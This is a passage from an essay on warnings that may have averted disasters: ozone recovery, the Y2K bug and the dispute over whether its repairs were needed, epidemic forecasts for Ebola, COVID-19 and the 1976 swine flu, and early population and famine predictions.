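The size of the hole in a single year is a poor guide to recovery because it depends heavily on the weather. In 2025 the hole was one of the weakest since 1992, and WMO (2026) calculated that its greatest ozone shortfall was over 25% below the 1990–2010 average. A year later the hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), which monitors the hole with NASA, attributes this to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that keeps cold air over Antarctica. Newman estimated that the 2026 hole would have been 1–2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their peak of around 2000. The hole averaged 9.6 million square miles that season, so the decline in these chemicals made it perhaps 10–20% smaller.

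In *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) looked for the pattern of change, by month and height, that a decline in these chemicals should produce, in order to separate recovery from weather. They found it in the satellite record with high statistical confidence.

Recovery also depends on governments keeping the rules up to date. Reimann and colleagues estimate that emissions from feedstocks could delay recovery in the mid-latitudes by about seven years. Hydrofluorocarbons, which were among the replacements for ozone-depleting chemicals, don't destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments amended the treaty at Kigali to phase them down. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate from the 2022 assessment that the phase-down will avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100.

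### Why the evidence is so good

When people act on a conditional forecast, usually nobody can check what would have happened otherwise. The ozone forecast is a partial exception because people acted too late to prevent all the harm. Chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere rose to more than three times their natural level, and ozone fell. Scientists could therefore check the chemistry against real damage before using it to calculate the damage avoided. They could check it again when the chemicals declined and Antarctic ozone began to recover.

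The early forecasts were right that chlorine from CFCs would destroy ozone, but the estimates of how much kept changing, and none of them included an Antarctic hole. The official estimate of ozone loss was lowest in 1984, the year before the hole was reported. Someone who had judged the danger by the latest estimate, or by how far the estimates had fallen, would have relaxed too soon.

A world without the treaty was also easier to simulate than most averted disasters would be. Researchers modelling a war that didn't happen have to guess what frightened leaders would have done, but the reaction between chlorine and ozone doesn't depend on what people believe. The only human behaviour that ozone researchers have to guess is how much of the ozone-depleting chemicals people would have made, and they can vary that amount to see what changes.

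Finally, the predicted ozone loss had a specific cause, chemicals made by a fairly small number of companies that could develop substitutes. Governments knew what to ban and could check whether factories had stopped making them. A forecast that civilisation is in decline gives governments no comparable action to take, and historians would have no obvious way to tell whether anyone had acted on it.

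## The year 2000 computer bug: prepared and unprepared countries compared

In the late 1990s the whole world faced the same computer fault and deadline, 1 January 2000. Some countries spent years and billions of dollars preparing, while others did very little, so researchers could compare them. They can't do this for ozone because every country shares one atmosphere.

### A negative number of years

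Computer memory was very expensive in the 1960s, so programmers stored years as two digits, such as 68 for 1968. They generally expected their programs to be obsolete before the century ended. But many of the programs were still running in the 1990s, and they often measured time by subtracting one year from another.

Suppose a bank pays 5% simple interest a year on $1,000 deposited in 1998. In 1999 its computer calculates that 99 − 98 = 1 year has passed and adds $50. In 2000 the total interest should be $100 for two years, but the computer calculates that 00 − 98 = −98 years have passed, which gives interest of −$4,900. The saver should have $1,100 but appears to owe the bank $3,900.

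The best repair, according to The Conversation, was to store all four digits of the year. Where there was no room for them, programmers could make the computer read 00 to 50 as 2000 to 2050 and 51 to 99 as 1951 to 1999. Embedded systems, the chips inside equipment such as lifts and power stations, were harder to fix because engineers sometimes had to replace the hardware.

### Predictions and spending

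The economist John Quiggin was one of a few Australian sceptics who argued in advance that people were exaggerating the danger of the Y2K bug. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he recalls predictions ranging from severe economic damage to "The End Of The World As We Know It". In January 1999, The Christian Science Monitor's *A tech-linked world faces 'Y2K'* reported a forecast that half of Japan's companies would suffer a "mission-critical failure", compared with 15% of American ones.

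Some of the gloomiest forecasts were conditional. John Koskinen, who coordinated the American government's preparations, recalled that experts had convinced him in early 1998 that the world as we knew it would end if nobody did anything more. By September 1999 people had done much more, and the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), set up under United Nations auspices, was predicting few or no serious disruptions.

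Estimates of the cost vary widely. Government Executive's *Y2K costs government, businesses $100 billion* (1999) cites a US Commerce Department estimate that American spending came to $365 per citizen. Tech Monitor and *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, also give figures from the market-research companies Gartner and International Data Corporation (IDC).

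| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | United States, 1995–2001 | About $100 billion |
| IDC | United States | $134 billion |
| Gartner | United States | $150–225 billion |
| IDC | World | $297 billion or $320 billion, in two reports |
| Gartner | World | $300–600 billion |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | World | $500 billion |

Some estimates made before 2000 were even higher. *Y2K cost savings will prove expensive* (1999) gives a range of $600 billion to $1.6 trillion. Consultants generally expected higher costs than the organisations that had to pay did. QSM, a company that estimates software costs, noted that consultants put the bill for the US Department of Defense alone at around $30 billion, when the entire federal government had budgeted $2.3 billion. The federal government eventually spent about $8.3 billion. Some Y2K spending went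 on new computers that organisations would have needed within a few years anyway, so not all of it was a cost of the bug.

### What went wrong on the day

Very little went wrong. In the first hour after midnight in New Zealand and Australia, the most serious fault reported was a bus-ticket machine that printed the wrong date. The Senate committee later collected reports of hundreds of problems from around the world. A bank's computer delayed $50 million in American health-insurance payments by a day, a military satellite system failed at its ground station, and 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down. A court in Bari, Italy, lost its 1999 data.

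The committee couldn't confirm that the date had caused every problem on its list. Machines also fail in ordinary weeks, and Computerworld's *Y2K* noted beforehand that connections to emergency call centres break down somewhere in the United States nearly every week. Some of the listed problems came from the repairs. In Manatee County, Florida, changes meant to fix the bug garbled utility bills, and 20,000 customers got theirs a month late.

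### Quiggin's case that most of the money was wasted

Quiggin's argument starts with the places that did little to prepare. The Italian body responsible for Y2K first met in February 1999, and Italy tried to repair only its critical systems. Eastern European countries almost ignored the bug because they had more pressing concerns. Many small firms and schools in English-speaking countries also did little. The British group Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. But none of these places had serious trouble.

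People who had worked on the repairs were puzzled too. Maggie Parent, who represented the bank Morgan Stanley Dean Witter in an international Y2K group, said they had expected "some significant blowouts" in countries that started late, according to *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bugs' bite wasn't worse*.

Quiggin argues that anyone could have predicted this during 1999. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year in 1999, so their accounting programs already had to handle the new dates. Experts had also predicted failures on 1 January and 9 September 1999, but both dates passed quietly. Gartner expected 35% of all failures to happen in 1999, which would leave about twice as many for 2000. Since nobody had reported a failure in a critical system, Quiggin concludes that the best estimate for 2000 was also zero, even if people made no further repairs.

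This inference is a little hasty, because a year without critical failures can be luck. If such failures occur independently and three were expected in 1999, there was still about a 5% chance of seeing none. On Gartner's proportions, five or six would then have been expected in 2000. That many failures would still be far less serious than what the worst forecasts predicted, so the quiet dates were strong evidence against those forecasts, at least for accounting systems. They were weaker evidence about embedded chips that might fail only when the calendar year changed.

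Quiggin had a separate reason not to worry about embedded chips. Replacing a chip's battery would usually reset its date, so a machine that depended on the right date would already have failed. Test results supported him. According to the Senate committee, experts in late 1998 and early 1999 had expected 2–3% of embedded chips to fail, but tests in the last quarter of 1999 suggested 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower.

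Finally, he argues that it would have been cheaper to repair most systems only when they failed, a policy he calls "fix on failure". Computers had always made mistakes, including leap-year errors, and organisations knew how to cope. In an invented example, a company has 1,000 systems, 5% of them contain a serious date fault, and finding and fixing faults in advance costs $1,000 per system. Checking every system costs $1 million. Waiting for the 50 faulty systems to fail costs $250,000 if each failure costs $5,000, but $5 million if each costs $100,000. With these figures, checking in advance saves money only if each failure would cost more than $20,000.

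Quiggin would have checked a few systems that had to work continuously, such as an aircraft's navigation computer, and left most others alone. He accepts that the repairs prevented some relatively minor problems and brought some other benefits. But he concludes that most of the money organisations spent specifically on Y2K, including an estimated A$12 billion in Australia, was wasted.

### Did the repairs protect people who made none?

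One reply is that Italy benefited from other people's work. Software companies corrected their products for their largest customers and then sent the same patches to everyone. The Conversation argues that these patches protected people who had not prepared.

In *How the Internet Reduced Y2K Damages*, the software researcher Capers Jones (2000) describes how companies such as IBM and Microsoft posted the status of their products online, so that repair teams everywhere could see what needed fixing. He believes that without the Internet, problems might have been at least ten times as common. He gives no data for this figure, and he had his own forecast to defend. According to Tech Monitor, he had forecast a total American cost of $277 billion, including litigation.

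There is better evidence that repairs became cheaper. The International Y2K Cooperation Center reports that repairing a business program cost $1–2 per line in 1996, and that people expected the price to exceed $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. Instead, automated tools cut it to a few cents. Countries that started late could therefore do the same work for much less, which partly explains their low spending.

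Stuart Umpleby, an American management researcher, heard at a meeting of Y2K managers in January 2000 that Italy had done more than its government realised. *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2001) reports that Italy's coordinator began asking the main utilities about their preparations and was told, "It's been fixed." Multinational companies that relied on these utilities seem to have helped them with the repairs without telling the government. Shell, for example, held training sessions and shared its lists of vulnerable equipment in the countries where it operated.

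Quiggin anticipated the argument that late starters had "piggybacked" on American work, and gave two answers. First, according to the official account, people had to check vast numbers of individual devices, and an American engineer could not check a lift in Naples. Second, if Italy could save money by letting others go first, Australia could have done the same.

The first answer understates the effect of shared information. Once engineers had tested one model of lift and found it safe, owners of the same model elsewhere didn't need to repeat the test. Umpleby adds that only six to eight manufacturers made the control systems that caused the most concern, which balance loads in power grids and pipelines. The second answer is a fair criticism of Australia, which might have saved money by waiting. But it doesn't show that the world as a whole spent too much, because if everyone had waited,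 there would have been no tools or lists to share.

### Were the unprepared countries less exposed?

Another reply is that countries with fewer computers had fewer systems that could fail. This is plausible for very poor countries, but Quiggin calls it absurd for Italy, where computers were widely used. He also points out that the oldest programs were supposed to be the most likely to fail, so countries with outdated computers should have suffered most.

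The International Y2K Cooperation Center's own figures support his argument. It compared 50 countries on an index of Y2K spending, adjusted for the number of automated systems in each country. The index still ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, so having fewer computers can't fully explain the gap unless the adjustment was very poor. The Center also attributes the gap to late starters' lower costs and to some countries' spending being easier to see.

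Operators could also often run old equipment by hand, an advantage that Quiggin leaves out. According to Umpleby, the automatic controls of coal, oil and gas power stations in Russia and Ukraine had date faults, and the staff operated the plants manually.

### Faults that nobody reported

There were certainly more failures than people heard about. The Senate committee found that 32 countries, including Australia, Britain and Germany, had reported no incidents on the Cooperation Center's website, even though reliable news services had described incidents in those countries. In Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, Robert Bennett, the committee's chairman, said many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their problems.

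But faults that the public didn't notice also support Quiggin's argument. In surveys before the new year, over 70% of American companies said they had already had Y2K faults, almost none of which the public had noticed. President Clinton's Y2K council gave this as a reason why so few small businesses had reported problems. Quiggin replies that if a business can fix a fault before its customers notice, it didn't need an expensive programme to find the fault in advance.

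### Faults in critical systems

The best evidence that the repairs were needed comes from tests of particular systems. According to Umpleby, engineers learned in spring 1999 that the computers monitoring nuclear reactors in Russia and Ukraine could not handle the new date. Without repairs, operators would have had to shut the reactors down. A reactor stays hot for months after it stops and needs electricity to pump its cooling water. The remaining power stations could not have supplied both the reactors and the population in winter, and Russia planned to supply the reactors first. American and European organisations helped local engineers make the essential repairs, and the winter passed without this shortage.

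In this case people knew which system was faulty and what they would have to do if it wasn't fixed, so the danger did not depend on guesses about how many unknown chips might fail. However, Umpleby relies on the accounts of participants, who had reason to describe their work as necessary.

Quiggin heard similar accounts from programmers who replied to *Y2K*, an essay he wrote 25 years after the event. One had worked on software for medical laboratories in the late 1990s, and said his team had found problems that would have affected a company serving millions of patients in Queensland. A failure would have delayed urgent tests while perishable samples piled up. In the essay and his answers to the replies, Quiggin accepted that fixing such systems was important and that the repairs had succeeded. He complained about having to consider, at a government body that mainly produced reports, whether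 microwave ovens were compliant.

### The last dollar and the first

Italy repaired some critical systems, received patches and information from abroad, and had help from multinational companies, so comparing it with Australia does not compare inaction with action.

| What the world does | Spending | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1,000 |
| Repairs critical systems and shares the results | 10 | 50 |
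| Checks everything | 100 | 40 |

The difference between prepared and unprepared countries resembles that between the last two rows. The extra 90 units of spending prevent only 10 units of damage, so most of the money is wasted, as Quiggin says. But the first 10 units prevent 950 units of damage. Both sides can be right, because a warning can avert a disaster and still cause people to spend ten times as much as they needed to.

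The figure of 1,000 is the weak point. We can't use any country to see what would have happened if everyone had ignored the bug, because every country benefited from repairs made elsewhere. If the true figure was 60, even the useful part of the effort prevented very little. The faults in reactors and laboratories suggest that the figure was considerably higher than 60, but they don't support the forecasts of general collapse, which relied heavily on the failure of embedded chips that turned out to be safe.

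IDC tried to estimate the excess spending by surveying 10,000 organisations in 17 countries. It concluded that hype had cost the world $70 billion, according to Barton's *Y2K 'hype' cost billions say researchers*. That is a little under a quarter of IDC's estimates of total spending, much less than Quiggin's "most". Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's Y2K commission, replied that complaining afterwards was like saying, "I wasted my fire premium because my house didn't burn down."

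Logan is right that people should judge a precaution by what they knew when they took it. Joe Weiss of the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body, admitted at the January meeting that engineers had been fairly confident the power grid would work but could not be sure. But organisations can still spend too much on a reasonable precaution. By Quiggin's own account, the evidence against a large programme was available in early 1999 and decisive by the middle of that year, so his criticism applies much better to spending in late 1999 than to spending in 1997.

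### Did it take a scare?

Programmers had known about the two-digit fault since at least the 1980s. One who started work in that decade told Quiggin that companies had left it in place even while overhauling their programs, when it would have been cheap to fix. Most repairs began only in the late 1990s, when the deadline was close and the forecasts had become frightening. The laboratory programmer thought the public alarm had probably been necessary to get the work funded.

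The evidence is therefore unusually strong that people predicted the harm, that those in charge believed them, and that they acted on the warning. Managers might have done some of the same work without any alarm, since they would have started to see faults as the deadline approached and their computers processed later dates. The work averted disaster in some critical systems, but probably not in most of the others.

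The alarm was also dangerous, because fear that banks' computers would fail could have caused runs like the one in Merton's parable. The Cooperation Center knew of at least one bank that ran out of cash and shut for a day. After years of trying to draw attention to the bug, governments spent the last months of 1999 trying to keep people calm.

### Who gets the credit for a quiet outcome

Quiggin also explains why organisations might overspend even if nobody set out to mislead them. A manager who recommended waiting for failures would get little thanks for saving money, but would be blamed if a system broke down. Recommending that everything be checked carried almost no risk, because if nothing happened, the manager could credit the checks. The preparedness paradox makes useful precautions look wasteful when nothing goes wrong, but people who took useless precautions can also claim that they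 worked.

The risk of lawsuits made these incentives stronger. A company that had knowingly left its computers unrepaired would have been easy to sue after a breakdown, especially in the United States, but it would not have been sued for making unnecessary repairs. Quiggin thinks this helps explain why spending was heaviest in English-speaking countries, where courts play a larger part in assigning blame. The US Commerce Department's *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* adds that regulated companies and government agencies could pass on their costs, which gave them good reason to try to fix every fault.

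These incentives to exaggerate are a reason to discount the testimony of people who ran the programmes, but those people may still have been right, and the incentives don't show that the programmes were useless. Quiggin had an interest too, since he had predicted in print that the bug might never cause problems.

Organisations could have gathered better evidence by keeping copies of their unrepaired programs, running them on spare computers with the clock set to 2000, and recording what each fault did. That would have shown directly what the repairs to those programs had prevented, although not how failures in different organisations might have combined. Quiggin found no serious evaluation of any kind. The Australian government's 17-page account of its programme did not weigh the benefits against the costs.

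## Epidemic forecasts set against what happened

Epidemiologists often publish one forecast of how many people will fall ill if nobody does anything new, and another of how many will if people take particular measures. They state these conditions in advance, so nobody has to add them afterwards to defend the forecast. If people take the measures, anyone can compare the second forecast with what happened, but the first, which usually gets the headlines, remains untested.

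Epidemic forecasts are very sensitive to behaviour. Suppose 100 people have a disease and each patient infects 1.5 others on average. The tenth round of infection then produces nearly 5,800 new cases. If people become careful enough that each patient infects only 0.9 others, the tenth round produces about 35.

### Ebola in West Africa, 2014

By the end of August 2014, the World Health Organization had counted 3,685 Ebola cases in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Ebola spreads through bodily fluids, which remain infectious after death, so relatives who wash a body for burial can catch it. In late September, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a forecast for Liberia and Sierra Leone.

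*Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014) divided patients into those in treatment units, those at home or in the community with precautions such as safe burial, and those at home with no effective isolation. In the model, patients in these groups infected 0.02, 0.03 and 0.3 people a day respectively, as listed in CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015). Patients stayed infectious for six days, so one without effective isolation infected an average of 1.8 others. Only 18% of Liberian patients were isolated or taking precautions, which works out at about 1.5 new infections per patient overall. If 70% had been, the average would have been about 0.65, and the epidemic would have shrunk.

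Meltzer and colleagues projected that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have 550,000 reported Ebola cases by 20 January 2015 if the August trend continued "without additional interventions or changes in community behavior". They multiplied this by 2.5 to allow for unreported cases, giving 1.4 million. Nearly all of these cases would have been in Liberia, amounting to almost a third of its population, because Sierra Leone's epidemic was growing much more slowly. But they projected that the epidemic would be almost over by 20 January if 70% of patients were isolated or taking precautions by late December.

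The forecasters warned that people might change their behaviour spontaneously, and that it might be better to project only about three months ahead instead of the nearly five they had projected. They also wrote that the higher projections would become very unlikely as governments carried out the measures they had just promised.

The three countries eventually reported 28,610 cases and 11,308 deaths (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2017, *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa*). The CDC compared its forecast with the reported cases for 27 December.

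| | Forecast without further action | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|
| **Liberia** | About 226,000 | 8,012 |
| **Sierra Leone** | About 7,600 | 9,409 |

Subtracting the second column from the first doesn't measure how many cases the response averted, because a forecast of what would happen without action can be too low or too high. For Sierra Leone the difference is about minus 1,800, although the country received thousands of treatment beds. The forecast was probably too low because CDC extrapolated from a slow August and the epidemic then sped up. Kucharski, Camacho and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring the impact of Ebola control measures in Sierra Leone*, used a different model and estimated that the response there averted 56,600 cases.

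### Why Liberia had so few cases

CDC later tried to estimate how much of the difference in Liberia came from isolating patients. Washington and Meltzer (2015), in *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, refitted the model to the actual cases, then removed all isolation and precautions from 23 September onwards.

| Liberia, total cases by 31 October 2014 | |
|---|---|
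| Original forecast without further action | About 23,000 |
| Refitted model with no isolation from 23 September | About 15,300 |
| Reported cases | 6,525 |

On these figures, isolation and precautions averted about 9,100 cases, a little over half the difference between the forecast and the outcome. The remaining difference of 7,000 or more cases must come from changes before 23 September or from error in the forecast. The 9,100 includes cases averted by families who buried their dead safely and avoided touching the sick, some perhaps without any official help.

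There is good evidence of error in forecasts of the West African Ebola epidemic. Chretien, Riley and George (2015), in *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, reviewed 66 modelling studies and found that 18 of the 22 forecasts that assumed no new response were too high. This alone doesn't prove much, because people did respond. But Chowell and colleagues point out that within single districts, cases grew more slowly than exponentially from early on. In Guéckédou, the Guinean district where the epidemic probably began, growth was already slower than exponential by April 2014, before any large-scale response.

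One reason the Ebola forecasts were too high is that most people caught the virus from relatives. Once it had infected everyone in a household, it had to reach another household to keep spreading, so growth slowed. But outbreaks kept starting in new districts, which made the national totals look exponential. Modellers did not get district figures from the World Health Organization until November, after the main surge.

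The epidemic may also have ended because the people who were especially exposed, such as health workers, had already been infected. Uekermann, Simonsen and Sneppen (2019), in *Exploring the contribution of exposure heterogeneity*, built a model in which this alone ended the epidemic, and it matched the total case counts well. But the model required a small group with over 1,000 times the usual risk to make up nearly half of all cases. Health workers had about 100 times the usual risk and accounted for less than 10% of cases. Uekermann and colleagues concluded that changes in behaviour and other interventions had probably played a major part.

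Funk, Ciglenecki and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of control strategies and behavioural changes*, made the clearest attempt to separate the effect of treatment beds from that of behaviour. They studied Lofa County in northern Liberia, which had 466 confirmed and probable Ebola cases. They estimated that the share of patients who sought care rose from 36% in June to 87% in October, and that there would have been 1.9 times as many cases without this rise. Meanwhile, the treatment centre grew from an official 10 beds, which had held up to 40 patients, to about 100. They estimated that there would have been 1.4 times as many cases if the centre had remained limited to 40 patients at a time, and 4.7 times as many if it had been limited to 10. These estimates are very uncertain. The interval for the effect of care-seeking runs from no effect to a factor of 109.

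Much of the rise in care-seeking in Lofa seems to have come before health workers began their campaigns. In July, villagers drove away an outreach team, and many people had doubted that Ebola was in their communities. They may have changed their minds because they saw neighbours die.

### Whether the Ebola forecast caused the response

Frieden and Damon (2015), in *Ebola in West Africa*, write that the forecast's worst case helped to stimulate a massive global response. Tom Frieden was CDC's director at the time. Chowell and colleagues, who criticise the forecasts, also think dire estimates were probably the catalyst.

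CDC published the forecast on 26 September, too late to have started the decline in Liberia's cases. They had peaked at about 600 a week in mid-September, and in Lofa they had been falling for a month. The forecast also mentions commitments that the American government and others had already made. Officials may have seen drafts before publication, and CDC had been pressing for more help all summer.

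The forecast could have mattered more in Sierra Leone, where cases peaked in mid-November. Researchers at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine estimated that introducing the treatment beds a month earlier would have prevented another 12,500 cases there. If the forecast brought the beds forward by even a week or two, it probably prevented thousands of cases. The importance of beds is disputed, though. *The Ebola outbreak, 2013–2016* notes that the United Nations met its target of two beds per patient only in January 2015, when cases were already declining in most areas.

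Frieden and Damon also defend the model by citing its forecast for Liberia if people acted, which was 10,000–27,000 cases by January 2015. They put the actual figure at 8,500–24,000. (Both upper figures allow for unreported cases.) This is a fair kind of test, since people did act, but the match depends on the choice of scenario. In the original report, the scenario they cite assumes that isolation increases from 24 August. Another assumes that it increases from 23 September, and gives a peak of 1,335 cases a day, roughly 15 times the actual peak.

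### COVID-19 and the Imperial College report

On 16 March 2020, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues at Imperial College London published the best-known forecast of the COVID-19 pandemic, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*. They projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if governments imposed no controls and people did not change their behaviour. They assumed that each patient would infect about 2.4 others at first and that 0.9% of infected people would die.

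Ferguson and colleagues then compared two policies. Mitigation meant slowing the epidemic by isolating patients and their households and protecting the old. It would roughly halve the deaths, but they calculated that even the best version would need eight times as many critical-care beds as hospitals could provide. Suppression meant adding social distancing for everyone, and probably closing schools, until each patient infected fewer than one other person on average. With schools closed, deaths over two years would be in the thousands or tens of thousands, depending largely on how early the measures began. People would have to keep returning to the restrictions until a vaccine arrived.

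According to the British government's page on the report, the modelling informed policy in Britain and elsewhere. On the day the report was published, Prime Minister Boris Johnson asked people to avoid pubs and unnecessary contact. Schools closed to most pupils that week, and a legal lockdown followed on 23 March. Before the report was published, the government's advisers had seen results from the model, results from other groups, and reports of overwhelmed hospitals in Italy. The forecast therefore very probably helped change policy, but nobody can say it did so alone.

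Neither of the report's extremes happened. By spring 2022, about 190,000 British death certificates had mentioned COVID-19. By then, Britain had gone in and out of lockdown and had been vaccinating people since December 2020.

### How many deaths did the restrictions avert?

Researchers from the same college produced the most widely quoted answer. In *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020) estimated that restrictions had averted 3.1 million deaths in 11 countries by early May 2020. They compared actual deaths with those in a model where the virus kept spreading as easily as it had at the start.

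The comparison counts everything that slowed the virus as an effect of government action, including what people would have done anyway. Imperial's March report had itself described "significant spontaneous changes in population behaviour" as highly likely without government orders. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2021) measured such changes in the United States by using mobile-phone data to compare neighbouring areas under different rules. They found that visits to businesses had fallen by 60 percentage points, of which legal restrictions explained only seven, and that people stayed away more where more people had died.

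The statistician Simon Wood inferred from the dates of deaths that infections in Britain were probably already falling before the lockdown of 23 March. In its November 2025 report on ministers' decisions, however, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that they had done "too little, too late", and that locking down a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England's first wave. This figure also comes from a model, so it depends on how much of the fall in infections the modellers attribute to the lockdown. The inquiry added that earlier, milder measures might have made a lockdown unnecessary.

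Another retrospective, *In Covid's Wake* (2025) by the political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, argues that American states with longer stay-at-home orders did not have lower death rates before vaccines arrived. That weakens the case for long lockdowns, but governors may have kept restrictions longer where the outbreak was worse, which would hide a benefit.

Sweden comes closer to showing what happens without a lockdown. It banned large gatherings and moved older pupils to distance learning, but kept shops, restaurants and primary schools open and relied mostly on advice. Gardner, Willem and colleagues (2020) used a model similar to Imperial's to forecast about 96,000 deaths by July under this policy. Unlike most forecasts in this dispute, this one assumed a policy that the country then followed. It was far too high, as fewer than 6,000 people had died by then.

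Sweden's death rate by that summer was still about five times Denmark's and ten times Norway's. If it had matched Norway's, about 5,000 fewer people would have died. That is many for a country of ten million, but a small fraction of the forecast's error of 90,000 deaths. The comparison with Norway is rough, because more infected travellers may have reached Sweden early on. Over 2020–2022 as a whole, Sweden's excess mortality (deaths above the number expected from earlier years) was among the lowest in Europe. Its official commission concluded in 2022 that relying on advice had been broadly right, but that the government should have acted earlier and more firmly that first spring.

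The Swedish evidence is a reason to doubt that lockdowns saved millions of lives. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that pessimism did, because the people who stayed at home without an order were presumably afraid of what would happen if they didn't. It remains unclear whether forecasts or news of deaths had frightened them.

### Swine flu, 1976

In early 1976, a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of a flu virus that normally infects pigs. Blood tests suggested that about 230 soldiers had caught it, so it was spreading from person to person. Scientists believed it resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and few people under 50 had any immunity to it.

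David Sencer, the director of the CDC, recommended vaccinating the whole population. Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in hens' eggs and needed months to make enough, so the government had to decide by spring to be ready for the following winter. Officials considered storing the vaccine until the virus reappeared, but they worried that flu would cross the country faster than they could distribute the doses. President Gerald Ford announced the programme on 24 March.

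*The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg's inquiry into the decision, criticised the fact that nobody had given Ford a probability. Experts later put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%. Even 2% could have justified a vaccine. The 1957 flu pandemic had killed about 70,000 Americans, and a 2% chance of that many deaths is equivalent to 1,400 deaths. A programme that prevented only half of them would save 700 lives on average.

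Vaccination began on 1 October, and about 45 million people, roughly a fifth of the population, were vaccinated within ten weeks. Doctors then began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. The government suspended the programme on 16 December. Lawrence Schonberger and colleagues (1979) found 532 cases among vaccinated people, around 30 of whom died. The condition also occurs without vaccination, but they estimated that the vaccine had caused just under one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, about 400 in all.

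The swine flu epidemic forecast in 1976 never came. It was clearly a false alarm rather than a disaster averted by vaccination, because the virus had disappeared from Fort Dix by the end of February, seven months before the first injection. Four-fifths of Americans remained unvaccinated, and other countries vaccinated very few people and had no epidemic either.

Deciding to make the vaccine still looks reasonable given what people knew in March, but starting to inject it in October is harder to defend. By then the virus had not appeared anywhere for months, even during the southern hemisphere's winter, and the officials had set no point at which they would reconsider. Storing the vaccine would have kept most of the protection without harming anyone.

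### Checking the assumptions

Once people have acted on a conditional forecast, the only way to check it is to check its assumptions. The assumptions behind these three warnings differed greatly in accuracy.

| Warning | Assumption | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Ebola in Liberia** | Cases would keep doubling every 15–20 days | Wrong: growth within districts soon slowed |
| **COVID-19 in Britain** | 0.9% of infected people would die | About right before vaccines, according to antibody surveys |
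| **COVID-19 in Britain** | People would not change their behaviour | Wrong, as the forecasters expected |
| **Swine flu** | The virus could spread widely among people | Probably wrong |

Imperial's figure of 510,000 deaths was based on a sound estimate of how deadly the virus was, but also on the assumption that people would carry on as normal while hundreds of thousands died. It was therefore almost certainly too high as a prediction of what would have happened without government action. It was still useful for showing that hospitals could not cope unless people changed their behaviour a great deal.

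The assumption about swine flu was the easiest to check, because the only outbreak had ended before Ford's announcement. Justin Lessler and colleagues estimated in *Transmissibility of swine flu at Fort Dix, 1976* (2007) that each infected soldier had passed the virus to about 1.2 others. The number was probably lower outside the base, because soldiers sleep in crowded barracks. If it was below 1, the virus would have died out without a vaccine.

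## Population growth and famine: what the warnings led to

Florence Gaub gives *The Population Bomb* (1968) as one example of a fear that prevented what people feared. In it, the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would soon starve, but deaths on that scale did not follow. Farmers in Asia and Latin America had begun planting much more productive wheat and rice, which saved many people from hunger, though a famine as large as Ehrlich predicted might not have happened even without these crops. His book came too late to have prompted the change, but many of the people who funded the development of the new crops had worried about overpopulation for years. The same worry led governments to sterilise millions of people against their will.

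### What the forecasters predicted

In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), the English clergyman Thomas Malthus argued that population doubles every 25 years if nothing checks it, while food production can at best grow by the same fixed amount in each 25-year period. After 225 years, population would be 512 times as large and food production only ten times as large. He thought such a gap could never arise, because hunger, disease and late marriage would always hold population down to what the land could feed. He expected most people to stay poor and gave no date for a catastrophe, though The Conversation summarises his argument as a prediction of wars, famines and societal collapse.

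The American ecologist William Vogt applied the idea to the whole planet in *Road to Survival* (1948). He argued that the same biological laws apply to people as to other animals, and that a species' population crashes when it exhausts its resources. He expected extensive famines in China within a few years. China did suffer the deadliest famine on record in 1959–61, but Mao Zedong's government caused it, largely by forcing farmers into communes and taking too much of their grain. Ehrlich read Vogt's book as a student, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*.

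In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation to past estimates of world population. Growth had been speeding up as the population got larger, and if that continued, the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026 (DeGeurin, 2026). The equation worked fairly well for decades. It predicted about 6.9 billion people for 2000, and the actual population was about 6.1 billion. But the growth rate had peaked in the 1960s and has since fallen by more than half.

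In *Famine 1975!* (1967), the brothers William and Paul Paddock, an agronomist and a retired diplomat, predicted that by 1975 there would be famines across the poor countries and too little American grain to feed them all. They proposed allocating the grain by triage, the way army doctors choose whom to treat when they can't treat all the wounded. Pakistan and Tunisia would get food, but India and Egypt would get none, because the Paddocks thought nobody could save them. If the American government had followed this advice, India's shortages might have turned into the famine the Paddocks predicted.

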